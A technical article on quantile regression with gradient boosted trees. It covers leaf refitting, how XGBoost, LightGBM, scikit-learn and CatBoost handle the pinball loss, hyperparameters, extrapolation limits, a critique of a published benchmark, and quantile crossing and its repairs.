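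Friedman's simulations give some idea of how much accuracy is lost overall by using the two-valued gradient, at least for the median. He generated 100 random smooth functions of ten inputs, added noise about as large as the signal, and compared boosting with squared error, absolute error and a compromise between them called the Huber loss. Each method had 5,000 training cases and another 2,500 for choosing the number of trees. With normally distributed noise, the average error of absolute-error boosting was 7.4% larger than that of the best method on each function, while squared-error boosting was only 0.2% behind the best. With extremely heavy-tailed noise, absolute-error boosting was 4.1% behind and squared-error boosting was 364.6% behind. Some of the 7.4% would remain with any algorithm, because the median of normal data is harder to estimate than the mean, so the figure is better read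 as an upper limit on the accuracy lost to the two-valued gradient in that setting. The limit may not hold for the 95% or 99% quantile, which Friedman didn't test.

### Why the leaves need refitting

The average gradient in a leaf is a coverage gap, not an amount of sales, so its size doesn't determine how far the leaf's prediction should move. In the 20-case example, both leaves have a gap of 0.1 in size, but one prediction needs to move down by 7 and the other up by 2.

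Without step 4, boosting would add the leaf averages times the learning rate, and the forecasts would move by 0.01 per tree. The x = 0 forecast would take 600 trees to fall from 16 to 10. If the same outcomes were in cents instead of dollars, it would take 60,000 trees, because the step stays at 0.01 whatever the units.

Friedman's more general algorithm rescales the whole tree by one multiplier, chosen to minimise the loss. This fixes the problem of units but still moves both groups by the same distance in opposite directions. In the example, one full-size tree rescaled this way reaches a mean loss of 0.775 at best, compared with 0.675 when each leaf is refitted separately. Friedman introduced separate leaf values for this reason, since a tree with J leaves already splits the data into J groups that can move independently.

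One could also choose the splits by the pinball loss directly. Friedman considered this for absolute error but preferred the two-stage approach because it is much faster. When the search moves a threshold past one more case, updating a squared error takes a couple of additions, while updating the loss around a median or other quantile takes more work because the quantile may move.

### The missing second derivative

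XGBoost and LightGBM, another widely used open-source library, do their boosting in a slightly different way. They approximate each case's loss by a parabola around the current forecast, with slope g (the gradient) and curvature h (the second derivative). If G and H are the sums of g and h over the cases in a leaf, the best value for the leaf is

$$w^*=-\frac{G}{H+\lambda},$$

as Nespoli and Medici derive, where λ is a penalty on large leaf values. For squared error (with the usual factor of one half) h is 1 for every case, so w* is the leaf's average error, shrunk a little by λ. One formula handles a wide range of losses, and the same two sums are enough to score every candidate split.

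The pinball loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The "parabola" is then a sloping line with no lowest point. The formula gives −G/λ, so the size of the step depends on the penalty and the number of cases. The x = 0 leaf in the example has G = 1, so with λ = 1 its value would be −1. If every case appeared a hundred times, its value would be −100. With λ = 0, the default in LightGBM, the formula divides by zero. XGBoost would reject every split before computing leaf values, because by default it requires a total h of at least 1 on each side.

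So the libraries make up a second derivative. According to Yao and Franklin, XGBoost's Python package has set h to the case's weight, which is 1 unless the user supplies another value. With h = 1, the split search is the same as Friedman's least-squares search, apart from the penalty and the bins, and the minimum on total h becomes a minimum number of cases. Yao and Franklin object that the procedure then uses only first-order information and loses some of the speed and efficiency of second-order boosting. They and others have proposed smoothed versions of the pinball loss, which have some real curvature near the kink.

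A made-up h still doesn't give sensible leaf values. In the example, the formula now gives −1/11 and +1/11, so boosting would be as slow as it was without the refit. Libraries therefore need a separate rule for setting leaf values.

### What each library does by default

scikit-learn, the general machine-learning library for Python, follows Friedman's algorithm in its `GradientBoostingRegressor`. The user sets the loss to "quantile" and gives the level, and the software refits each leaf with the quantile of its errors. LightGBM took its own leaf step from scikit-learn, according to b.telligent's *Quantile Regression With Gradient Boosted Trees*, a blog post by a data consultancy.

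LightGBM users can easily lose this step without noticing. When a user, HowardRiddiough, asked on the project's GitHub page about a custom quantile loss with an extra penalty, a LightGBM developer replied that the built-in quantile loss renews the leaf values with the quantile of the errors after growing each tree. A custom loss supplies only gradients and second derivatives, so the software skips the renewal. Anyone who writes the pinball loss as a custom objective, perhaps to make a small change, therefore gets a different and much slower algorithm.

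XGBoost added a built-in quantile loss in version 2.0, using what XGBoost's *Releases* call "adaptive trees". It grew a tree and then set each leaf to the quantile of outcome minus prediction, scaled by the learning rate. Version 3.4.0, released on August 4, 2026, dropped this method. According to XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release* (2026), XGBoost now sets leaf values for both the quantile loss and the absolute error using smooth approximations instead of line searches. The same settings can therefore produce different forecasts before and after the update, and nearly all published comparisons that use XGBoost's own quantile loss predate it.

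The older method had a drawback when training ran on several machines, because the median of a data set can't be calculated from the medians of its parts. According to XGBoost's version 3.3 documentation for the absolute-error loss, each machine computes its own leaf value and the software averages them, with no guarantee that the result is optimal. A smooth loss avoids this problem because it can be fitted using only sums, and a total can be calculated from the sums of its parts.

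Yandex's CatBoost lists the quantile loss among the objectives on its *Regression* page. Its default leaf method for that loss, "Exact", also refits the leaves. CatBoost differs from the others mainly in the shape of its trees, which by default use the same split condition at every node of a given depth.

| Library | Leaf values for the quantile loss | Trees | Learning rate | Tree size | Minimum per leaf |
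|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | τ-quantile of errors | 100 | 0.1 | depth 3 | 1 case |
| LightGBM | τ-quantile of errors | 100 | 0.1 | 31 leaves, any depth | 20 cases |
| XGBoost | smooth approximation since 3.4 | 10 or 100, depending on the interface | 0.3 | depth 6 | total h of 1 |
| CatBoost | τ-quantile of errors | 1,000 | 0.03 | depth 6 | 1 case |

These defaults can matter more than the choice of library. LightGBM's minimum of 20 cases per leaf prevents any split of the 20-case example, so its forecast would stay at 16 for both groups. The defaults also don't depend on τ, although a leaf big enough for a median may be far too small for a 99% quantile.

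### Settings that matter

The effect of the learning rate ν depends on the number of trees M. In the 20-case example, the share of the gap left after M trees is (1−ν)^M. With 100 trees, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves almost none of the gap, while a rate of 0.01 leaves 37%, so the forecasts are still pulled toward the overall quantile they started from. XGBoost's example of quantile regression uses a learning rate of 0.04 and at most 32 trees, which would leave 27%. Those settings are fine for a demonstration, but someone who copied them to another data set could blame the method for poor forecasts caused by using too few trees.

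Small learning rates usually improve accuracy enough to justify the extra trees they need. Friedman tested this on a simulated function of ten inputs, with 5,000 training cases and 11 leaves per tree. The table gives his results for absolute-error boosting, with error measured relative to the best constant forecast.

| Learning rate | Best number of trees | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 | 0.57 |
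| 0.5 | 19 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 0.38 |
| 0.125 | 307 | 0.35 |
| 0.06 | 509 | 0.35 |
| 0.03 | 937 | 0.35 |

Learning rates below about 0.125 bring no further gains and only lengthen training. Friedman found a similar pattern for other functions and tree sizes, though he said he didn't know why shrinking each step works so well. He advised using as many trees as is convenient, then setting the learning rate so that the fit is best near the last tree. Using too many trees did less harm with absolute error than with squared error.

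Modellers normally choose the number of trees by early stopping. They hold back some data, compute the loss on it after adding each tree, and stop when it hasn't improved for a set number of rounds. For a quantile model, this loss should be the pinball loss at the model's own quantile level, because squared error or the pinball loss at the median would give the number of trees that is best for forecasting the mean or median instead. In forecasting, the held-out data should also come from after the training period, because observations close in time resemble each other and a random sample of them makes an overfitted model look good.

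Early stopping is less reliable in the tails. With 500 held-out cases, only about five outcomes will fall above a perfect 99% quantile, and each counts 99 times as heavily per unit of error as an outcome below it. A couple of unusual weeks can therefore determine when training stops.

The suitable leaf size also depends on τ. In a leaf with 20 cases, the 90% quantile of the errors is the 18th smallest, so two cases lie above it, while the 99% quantile is the largest. On average, the largest of 20 independent draws exceeds only about 95% of new draws, so leaves of this size push a 99% forecast too low. A small learning rate reduces the effect, because each tree adds only a fraction of its leaf value and the next tree groups the cases differently. Even so, a sensible starting point is a leaf large enough that at least several cases are expected above the quantile. At the 99% level that means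 several hundred cases per leaf, which may limit each tree to a few leaves.

Maximum depth limits the number of splits between a tree's root and any leaf. A tree of depth 6 can have up to 64 leaves, which would average about 31 cases each with 2,000 training cases. LightGBM limits the number of leaves instead of the depth, so its trees can be lopsided, with one long branch that isolates a small group of cases. The minimum leaf size matters more in such trees.

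Subsampling grows each tree on a random portion of the cases, which makes the trees less alike and reduces overfitting. XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn all leave it off by default. XGBoost's documentation suggests a share of at least one half when sampling uniformly. In LightGBM, the share has no effect until users also set how often to draw a new sample. Subsampling reduces the benefit of large leaves, because if each tree uses half the data, each leaf's quantile is estimated from half as many errors.

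The best settings can differ between quantiles, as in an example from scikit-learn's *Prediction Intervals for Gradient Boosting Regression*. It uses 1,000 simulated cases with one input, a wavy relationship and skewed noise that grows with the input. The developers picked settings by hand for the median (200 trees of depth 2, a learning rate of 0.05 and at least 9 cases per leaf) and used them for the 5% and 95% quantiles too. The 5% model missed part of the wave. They then tuned the 5% and 95% models separately by cross-validation on the pinball loss. The search chose a learning rate of 0.2 and at least 20 cases per leaf for the 5% model, and 0.05 and at least 5 cases for the 95% model.

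The result for the 95% model is a little alarming, because the 95% quantile of five errors is the largest of them. The tuned lower quantile follows the curve better, but the tuned interval covered fewer test cases than the untuned one. With 750 training cases and a random search, much of the difference between the two sets of settings may well be luck. The developers note that the whole experiment would need to be repeated on resampled data to see how much the estimates vary.

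### One model per level

A median model is a poor substitute for a 95% quantile model. In scikit-learn's example, the model trained at the 95% level had a test pinball loss of 0.356 at that level, compared with 0.803 for the median model and 0.618 for a squared-error model. Each level needs its own gradients and leaf values, and usually its own sequence of trees.

Fitting 500 trees at each of 23 quantile levels produces 11,500 trees. With 31 leaves per tree, that is 356,500 leaf values, compared with 253 coefficients for the ten-input linear model at the same levels. Tuning with 20 combinations of settings and five-fold cross-validation at every level takes 2,300 training runs, so many people tune at a few levels and reuse the settings for the levels in between.

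Software improvements have greatly reduced the computation each run needs. scikit-learn's developers recommend their newer `HistGradientBoostingRegressor`, which bins the inputs, once there are about 10,000 cases. XGBoost can train a list of quantile levels in one run, which saves some programming and lets the levels share the binned data, but by default it still grows a separate tree for each level in every round. It can also grow one tree for all the levels, with a quantile for each level in every leaf, but its developers still class this option as experimental in version 3.4.

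## What trees capture that linear models miss, and the reverse

Quantile boosting and linear quantile regression minimise the same loss, so with plenty of data their forecasts differ mostly because of the functions each can fit. A linear model gives each input a single slope, while a sum of trees is a step function in which the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others.

### Two inputs that interact

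Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. The outcome is uniform between 0 and 10 when the inputs agree and between 0 and 30 when they differ, so the true 90% quantiles are 9 and 27.

A linear model without a product term forecasts β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and its best fit here is the constant 24. Swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs of any such forecast leaves its expected loss unchanged, because agreeing cases still agree and differing cases still differ. The average of the original and swapped forecasts is the same number in all four cases. Because pinball loss is convex, the expected loss of this constant is no higher than that of the original forecast. The best constant is the 90% quantile of all the outcomes together, which is 24. It lies above every outcome in the agreeing cases and 80% of the outcomes in the differing cases.

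| Inputs | True 90% quantile | Loss of the true quantile | Linear forecast | Coverage of the linear forecast | Loss of the linear forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 9 | 0.45 | 24 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Differ | 27 | 1.35 | 24 | 80% | 1.5 |
| All cases | | 0.9 | | 90% | 1.7 |

The linear forecast has nearly twice the loss it should, yet its overall coverage matches the nominal 90%. Coverage is also 90% when x₁ = 0, when x₁ = 1, and for each value of x₂, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in half the cases in each group and differ in the other half. Checking coverage one input at a time would therefore not reveal the problem.

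The linear model gives the right values if the forecaster adds the product x₁x₂ as an input, since 9 + 18x₁ + 18x₂ − 36x₁x₂ equals 9 or 27 as required. A tree of depth two doesn't need the product. It splits on x₁, then on x₂ on each side, and the leaf refit sets the four leaves to the right values. A tree of depth one splits on only one input, so any sum of such trees is a constant plus a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. With yes/no inputs, this is the same as the linear model without the product, so adding thousands of these trees won't bring the loss below 1.7.

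Trees of depth two can represent the pattern, but boosting may not find it easily. Boosting starts from 24 and chooses splits that separate groups with different coverage, so a first split on x₁ or x₂ offers no real gain. A split on x₂ separates cases with 100% coverage from cases with 80% only after a split on x₁. With 1,000 cases, each of those second-level splits gains about 5, while the first split gains 0.09 on average, the same as a split on an irrelevant input. If the data also contained ten irrelevant yes/no inputs, the first split would be on x₁ or x₂ only about one time in six. A depth-two tree that splits first on an irrelevant input has only one level left, which is not enough to represent the pattern. Each new tree is another chance to find the pattern, so boosting should eventually succeed, though it will fit some noise first.

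This perfect balance is a worst case. If x₂ were 1 in only 30% of cases, independently of x₁, a forecast of 24 would cover 94% of outcomes where x₁ = 0 and 86% where x₁ = 1. With 1,000 cases, the first split would then gain about 1.6, well above the gain expected from chance. The linear model would also capture part of the pattern, because x₁ would matter on average.

### Depth and the order of interaction

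A case passes through at most D splits to reach a leaf in a tree of depth D, so each leaf is defined by at most D inputs. Boosting adds trees together, which makes the model a sum of functions of at most D inputs each, however many trees it has. With depth one, the result is an additive quantile model made of steps instead of smooth curves. Depth two allows any pairwise interaction, and XGBoost's default depth of six allows interactions among up to six inputs. A lopsided LightGBM tree with the default 31 leaves can be up to 30 splits deep.

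A tree's depth is only an upper bound on the number of inputs whose interaction it can capture. A tree that splits on price three times, to bracket it between $3 and $4, uses three levels on one input. High-order interactions also leave little data in each group. Three yes/no inputs divide 1,000 cases into eight groups of 125, with about 12 outcomes above the 90% quantile in each. Six yes/no inputs make 64 groups of about 16, with one or two outcomes above it, which is very little data for estimating that quantile.

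### Thresholds, saturation and uneven spread

Suppose the shop's 90% quantile is 100 units with no price cut, rises by 5 units for each percentage point of discount up to 20%, and stays at 200 after that. If all discounts from 0% to 40% are equally common, the least-squares line for this curve starts at 125 and rises by 2.5 units per point. It is 25 units too high at no discount, 25 too low at 20%, and 25 too high at 40%. A shop that stocked to this line would run short during moderate promotions and overstock at small and large discounts. Trees approximate the rising part with a few steps and reproduce the flat part exactly.

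Thresholds are even easier for trees to capture. If customers respond only once the price drops below a competitor's, a tree can capture the jump with a single split, and the split search finds its location. A linear model can also do this with a 0/1 input or a spline, but the forecaster has to choose the jump's location for the input or put enough spline pieces near it.

The spread of the outcome can also depend on the inputs in ways that a linear model misses. Suppose daily electricity demand is uniform between 40 and 60 in mild weather and between 20 and 80 on very cold and very hot days. The median is 50 throughout, so temperature doesn't help predict it. The 90% quantile is 58 on mild days and 74 on extreme ones. A boosted model trained at that level separates the two groups because the share of outcomes below its current prediction differs between them. Linear quantile regression can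 fit a spread that widens steadily in one direction, as with Engel's households, but with a single slope on temperature it can't predict a high quantile at both extremes and a lower one in between.

Trees also depend less on how the forecaster prepares the inputs. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, note that multiplying an input by a constant leaves the trees unchanged. Taking its logarithm also leaves them unchanged, apart from small effects of where the software puts thresholds, because a split depends only on the order of the values. With a linear model, the forecaster has to choose between, for example, price and log price, because they give different models. LightGBM and XGBoost can also handle missing values directly, whereas the forecaster has to fill them in for a linear model.

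### Where a straight line does better

Trees need a lot of data to imitate a straight line. As a rough calculation, suppose the true 90% quantile rises in a straight line by four standard deviations of the noise across the range of one input. The noise is normal, and n cases are spread evenly over the range. A single tree with K equal steps makes an error by flattening the slope within each step, and another by estimating each step's level from only n/K cases. Its average squared error is about

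$$\frac{4^2}{12K^2}+\frac{2.9\,K}{n},$$

where 2.9 is τ(1−τ) divided by the squared density of the noise at its 90% quantile. With 1,000 cases the best choice is about ten steps, and the typical error is 0.21 standard deviations. A fitted line has a typical error of 0.08. The tree would need about 20,000 cases and 26 steps to match it. Boosting narrows this gap because its trees split in different places and their sum has many smaller steps, but the line still has the advantage when the relationship really is straight.

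The steps also make the forecast awkward to use for setting prices. It might stay the same as the price rises from $3.60 to $3.95, then jump at $3.96.

Beyond the range of the training data, the trees' forecast is constant. A boosted model gives a household with an income of 6,000 francs, above any in Engel's sample, the same forecast as the richest household in the data, while the linear forecast keeps rising with income. The trees' forecast becomes flat even before the end of the data, because LightGBM's minimum of 20 cases per leaf prevents any income threshold from separating the 20 richest households, so they all get the same forecast.

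Trees can't extrapolate a trend, which can make their forecasts badly wrong within weeks. Suppose a shop's 90% sales quantile grows by 2 units a week, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and the trees train on 100 weeks with the week number as an input. At best, the forecast for every later week equals the correct quantile for week 100. Instead of covering 90% of outcomes, it covers 61% five weeks later and 24% ten weeks later. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) attributes this limitation to the piecewise constant form of trees. Adding last week's sales as an input doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the trees treat a record high like the highest values they trained on.

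The flat forecast sometimes helps when an input is wrong. If someone types a price of $4,000 instead of $4, trees give the same forecast as they would for the highest price in the training data, while a linear model with a slope of −5 units per dollar lowers its forecast by about 20,000 units.

### Ways to make trees follow a trend

**Forecasting changes.** The most recent value y_t is known when the forecast is made, and adding a known number to an outcome adds the same number to each of its quantiles. The quantile for h weeks ahead is therefore

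$$q_\tau(y_{t+h})=y_t+q_\tau(y_{t+h}-y_t).$$

The trees predict the change from the last value, and the forecaster adds that value back. In the trend example, the ten-week change averages 20 units throughout the training data, so the trees no longer have to predict values outside the training range. In the influenza system Flusion, the trees forecast changes for a similar reason. Growth rates work too, because applying an increasing function to a variable applies the same function to its quantiles. The forecaster predicts a quantile of the log ratio of the future value to y_t, takes the exponential and multiplies by y_t.

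However, y_t has noise of its own. In the example, the standard deviation of the change is about 14 rather than 10, and the 90% quantile of the change is 18 units above its average instead of 13. The forecast is wider than necessary unless the trees also have an input that measures how unusual last week was, such as its gap from the recent average. Another option is to measure changes from that average instead of from y_t.

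**Detrending.** The forecaster fits a trend, boosts trees on what remains, and adds the trend back to the trees' forecasts. With 100 weeks of data, the fitted trend line in the example is typically off by a little over 2 units ten weeks ahead. That figure assumes growth continues in a straight line, and the main risk is that it won't.

Several methods replace the constant in each leaf with a small linear model. *Gradient Boosting With Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (2018) does this for boosting and reduces computation by limiting how many inputs each leaf's model uses. *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators* (2019) fits a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large slopes, in each leaf. The resulting trees were much shallower and predicted just as well. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) uses linear leaves and randomly placed thresholds to adapt random forests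 to extrapolation.

However, a linear model in a leaf can give extreme forecasts, especially if it is fitted to few cases. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) therefore truncates the leaf models. PILOT beat other tree methods on data sets where linear models are known to fit well, and it beat other linear-leaf trees on data sets where ordinary trees usually do well.

Linear leaves fitted by ridge or least squares estimate the mean. Estimating a quantile would instead require a linear quantile regression within each leaf, which is slower and needs more data. Twenty cases in a leaf provide little evidence about the level of a 90% quantile, and even less about its slope.

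*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* uses trees to predict the parameters of a conventional forecasting model rather than the forecast itself. If the trees predict growth of 2 units a week, the forecast keeps rising after the training data ends, even though the growth rate can't leave the range the trees learned.

A linear model and trees can be combined by starting boosting from the forecasts of a linear quantile regression instead of the usual constant. The linear model captures the trend, and the trees correct it for groups where too many or too few outcomes fall below its forecast. Outside the range of the training data, the trees' correction stays constant while the linear forecast keeps following its slope. LightGBM and XGBoost both accept starting forecasts, though LightGBM users must add them back when predicting. The combination keeps the linear model's weaknesses, including its response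 to a mistyped price. It also doesn't help with the two interacting inputs, because the linear model forecasts 24, the same value boosting would have started from.

### A benchmark on 122 data sets

Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025), in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*, compared LightGBM with linear quantile regression on 122 data sets of 47 to 40,768 cases. They also tested a single decision tree that predicts quantiles and their main interest, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. They took the data sets from SRBench, a standard collection for testing symbolic regression, and kept only those with noisy outcomes.

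They forecast the median and the 90% quantile with five-fold cross-validation, and tuned LightGBM and the single tree separately for each data set. They divided each pinball loss by the range of the outcome so that data sets with large units wouldn't dominate. Coverage error is the absolute gap between the actual coverage and τ. The table gives averages over the data sets.

| Model | Loss, τ = 0.5 | Loss, τ = 0.9 | Coverage error, τ = 0.5 | Coverage error, τ = 0.9 |
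|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.039 |
| Linear quantile regression | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.065 | 0.287 |
| Single quantile tree | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| Symbolic regression | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.082 | 0.049 |

On these figures, LightGBM's loss is 29% lower than the linear model's at the median and 58% lower at the 90% quantile. But the linear model's coverage error of 0.287 looks wrong. A linear quantile model with an intercept has almost exactly the right coverage on its training data. For one data set, with 250 cases and 5 inputs, the under-coverage formula gives a shortfall of only about 0.01 on new data, but the reported coverage error is 0.46.

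A missing intercept would explain this, and the paper's appendices suggest that the model had none. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst measure a linear model's size by counting one point for each weight and one for the intercept. Their linear model has size 124 on a data set with 124 inputs and size 50 on sets with 50 inputs. With an intercept, the sizes would be 125 and 51. They cite statsmodels, a Python statistics library, for the linear model. Arel-Bundock's *Source code for statsmodels.regression.quantile_regression* (2013) estimates one weight for each input column supplied and adds no intercept. For least squares, the statsmodels documentation tells users to add the intercept themselves, which is easy to forget.

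A penalty on the slopes can't explain the linear model's training coverage. The code has no such penalty, and the researchers tuned only the model's maximum number of iterations. Even if a penalty shrank the slopes, the training coverage would stay intact as long as the intercept was free to move.

The pattern of errors also fits this explanation. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of SRBench's problems of this type are variations on one simulated function, the Friedman function. *Friedman-datasets fri_c0_500_5* (jaakkopeltonen, 2010) gives the formula, and its sample rows of inputs and outcomes are centred near zero. A linear model with no intercept has to pass through the origin, so on centred data its forecasts sit in the middle of the outcomes, and about half the outcomes fall below them. At τ = 0.9 that is a coverage error of about 0.4, and the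 reported errors on the Friedman sets run from 0.39 to 0.51. At τ = 0.5, half the outcomes should fall below the forecasts, which would explain why the same linear model is the best calibrated of the three interpretable models at the median, according to the paper's significance tests. On most of the other data sets its error at τ = 0.9 is small, probably because inputs that are always positive can stand in for an intercept.

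The losses show the same pattern. If outcomes exceed the forecast by A on average (counting zero when they don't) and fall short of it by B, the mean pinball loss is τA + (1−τ)B. For a forecast in the middle of the outcomes, A equals B and the loss is the same at every level. The linear model's loss is 0.059 at both levels, while the other models' losses fall by 40% to 50% between the median and the 90% quantile. With normal errors, a correct 90% quantile has 44% of the median's loss, and for LightGBM the ratio was 60%. Applying these ratios to 0.059 suggests that a linear model with an intercept would have scored between 0.026 and 0.035 at τ = 0.9, against LightGBM's 0.025. On this rough estimate, LightGBM could have anything from a clear lead to almost none.

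The comparison at the median is more trustworthy, since a missing intercept does less damage there. Even so, it favours flexible models by design. The Friedman function is

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20\,(x_3-0.5)^2+10\,x_4+5\,x_5+\text{noise},$$

which has an interaction and a curve that no plain linear model can fit. When half the data sets contain the same interaction, a win for LightGBM mostly confirms that trees find interactions when they exist. Aldeia and colleagues limited these sets to a quarter of their revised benchmark because of the bias. The paper's significance tests also compare only the interpretable models, so none of them covers the gap between LightGBM and the linear model.

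LightGBM's results also deserve caution. A single tree beat it on average loss at both levels, which is unusual for a well-tuned boosted model. The researchers list the learning rate, depth, number of leaves and leaf size as tuned settings, but not the number of trees. LightGBM did badly on some of the smallest sets. On US crime data with 47 cases and 13 inputs, its median loss was 0.12 against the linear model's 0.06, and on another set with 50 cases it was 0.08 against 0.01. However, its coverage error of 0.039 at the 90% quantile is close to what chance alone produces, because a perfect forecast would average about 0.024 on test sets of 100 cases.

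## From separate quantiles to one distribution

LightGBM and linear quantile regression both train a separate model for each quantile level, but forecasting a whole distribution requires the quantiles to be consistent with each other. As *Nonparametric Quantile Regression* (2022) points out, true conditional quantiles never fall as the level rises, but curves estimated separately for two levels may not keep that order. If the 85% forecast is above the 90% forecast, a problem called quantile crossing, the implied distribution gives a negative probability to the values in between.

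### Why trees cross

With one input, the lines for two quantile levels cross at most once, often near or beyond the edge of the data, as they do for Engel's households. Tree forecasts can cross anywhere because they change in steps, and the locations of those steps are fitted separately for each quantile level.

Suppose the shop's weekly sales drop by 30 units once the price reaches $4, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 25. The 85% and 90% quantiles are 130 and 136 below $4, and 100 and 106 from $4 up. The trees for the 85% level place the step at $4.00, but a few unusual weeks shift it to $3.90 in the trees for the 90% level. At $3.95, the 85% forecast is 130 and the 90% forecast is 106.

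The forecasts cross because the jump of 30 units is larger than the 6-unit gap between neighbouring quantiles. The same jump wouldn't make the 10% and 90% quantiles cross, because they are 64 units apart. Crossing is therefore mostly a problem when forecasting many quantile levels.

As a rough calculation, suppose each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation one tenth that of the noise. Then the 50% and 55% forecasts cross in about 19% of cases, and the 85% and 90% forecasts in about 4%. These rates are probably too high, because the models share training data and so their errors aren't independent. Yao and Franklin add that crossing is especially common for inputs unlike those in the training data.

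### Repairing the forecasts afterwards

The simplest way to repair crossed quantile forecasts is to sort them. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) derives sorting by treating the forecasts as draws from a distribution and taking the quantiles of those draws. Sorting works on forecasts from any method.

Sorting never raises the total pinball loss, and the proof is short. The pinball loss of a forecast q equals τ(y − q) plus the amount, if any, by which q exceeds y. Suppose the forecast for level τ₁ is a, the forecast for a higher level τ₂ is b, and a is larger than b. If we swap them, the sum of the excess amounts stays the same, and the rest of the loss falls by

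$$(\tau_2-\tau_1)(a-b).$$

This reduction in loss is the same whatever the outcome. For the shop at $3.95, it is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2. Sorting a longer list is a series of such swaps, each of which reduces the loss.

The guarantee covers only the total loss, with every level weighted equally as in the WIS, so the loss at a single level can rise. If sales are 120, the swap cuts the loss at the 90% level from 12.6 to 1.0 but raises the loss at the 85% level from 1.5 to 11.9.

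Isotonic regression is a gentler repair that finds the ordered list closest to the original forecasts in squared distance, which amounts to averaging neighbours that are out of order. Here both forecasts become 118. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues, 2026) uses this repair and cites a proof by Fakoor and colleagues that it never worsens the WIS. For two levels, this follows from the convexity of the pinball loss. The loss at the average is at most halfway between the losses of the crossed and swapped forecasts, and the swapped forecasts have the lower loss.

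The table gives the expected total loss of the two forecasts at $3.95, where true sales have a mean of 104.

| Forecasts | 85% level | 90% level | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 130 | 106 | 15.0 |
| Sorted | 106 | 130 | 13.8 |
| Isotonic | 118 | 118 | 12.5 |
| True quantiles | 130 | 136 | 10.2 |

Neither repair recovers the true quantiles, and sorting moves the 85% forecast away from its correct value. Isotonic regression does better here, but if sales were 105, the sorted forecasts would have the lower loss. Isotonic regression also gives two quantile levels the same value, which puts a 5% probability on selling exactly 118 units.

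### One tree for all levels

The alternative is to prevent most crossings during training. A joint tree uses one set of splits for all quantile levels and stores a value for each level in every leaf. The software usually chooses the splits with the largest gain summed over the levels. Every level's forecast then changes at the same places, so the mistake in the shop example can't happen.

Quantile forecasts from joint trees can still cross. With the leaf refit, the first tree cannot cause crossing, because each new forecast is a weighted average of the overall quantile and the leaf's own quantile, and both are in the right order. From the second tree on, cases in the same leaf can have different current forecasts, and no constraint links the correction at one level to the correction at the next.

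In practice the remaining crossings are few. Nespoli and Medici forecast a local grid's hourly electricity load 24 hours ahead at 11 quantile levels. Their benchmark was 264 separate LightGBM models, one for each combination of hour and level. Joint trees with the leaf refit produced a negligible number of crossings, far fewer than the benchmark. The joint trees' quantile scores were similar to the benchmark's, and one version of them beat it at most horizons.

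Chapelle and colleagues go further to save computing time. In each round, their algorithm picks one level at random, grows an ordinary tree on that level's gradients, and then refits every leaf for all the levels. On baseball players' salary data, XGBoost took more than 50 times as long to train 128 levels as to train one. The new algorithm took little longer for dozens of levels than for one, with a similar WIS. On a simulated data set with 20 levels, more than half of XGBoost's quantile curves crossed, while none of the new algorithm's did.

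A drawback of joint trees is that all quantile levels share one set of groups. Yao and Franklin note that separate models can fit each quantile better, and that joint trees would do badly if the outputs were very different. Sharing groups also means that all levels have the same leaf size, even though extreme quantiles need larger leaves.

A stricter approach makes the quantile level an input and forces the forecast to rise with it. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) does this with lattice networks, a kind of neural network that can enforce such a constraint, so quantiles cannot cross at any level. XGBoost and LightGBM can also force a forecast to rise with an input, so the same method could in principle work with trees. The modeller would have to copy every training case for each level and use a custom loss, and would lose LightGBM's leaf refit.

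### Giving the loss some curvature

Joint trees matter most in XGBoost, whose standard leaf formula needs a second derivative that the pinball loss lacks. Several researchers have therefore replaced the pinball loss with a smooth approximation.

Yao and Franklin use convolution smoothing, which statisticians developed for linear quantile regression. It averages the pinball loss over small random shifts of the outcome:

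$$\ell_h(q,y)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[L_\tau(q,\;y+hV)\bigr].$$

Here V is a random number with a symmetric density K, such as the normal, and the bandwidth h sets how far the outcome shifts. The second derivative of this loss is K(u/h)/h, where u = y − q is the error. It is largest when the outcome is near the forecast and shrinks as the error grows.

The formula also explains the bias, because a model that minimises this loss learns the τ-quantile of y + hV, which is more spread out than y. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and V is standard normal, every quantile is 2% too far from the median with h = 0.1 and 41% too far with h = 0.5.

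A small h brings its own trouble, because then almost no cases have any curvature. The standard formula divides by the total curvature in a leaf, so the leaf values become erratic. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*, designed a loss to soften this problem. It is the formula above with a heavy-tailed density for V, and its curvature is

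$$\frac{2}{\pi s}\left(1+\frac{u^2}{s^2}\right)^{-2},$$

where s plays the part of h. For an outcome two standard deviations from the forecast, with s = 0.1, this is about 1,900 times the curvature of the logistic smoothing that people had used in neural networks.

The curvature is still only 0.00004. If a leaf has 20 cases whose outcomes are all two standard deviations above the 90% forecast, XGBoost's formula, with its default penalty, would raise the forecast by 18 standard deviations when 2 would be right. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore recommend capping each leaf value at 0.5 and using a learning rate of 0.05. With the cap, the curvature no longer determines how far such a leaf moves. They also advise standardising the outcomes, keeping the smoothing parameter s between 0.05 and 0.1, and switching off the minimum total curvature per leaf, which would otherwise prevent a leaf like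 this one.

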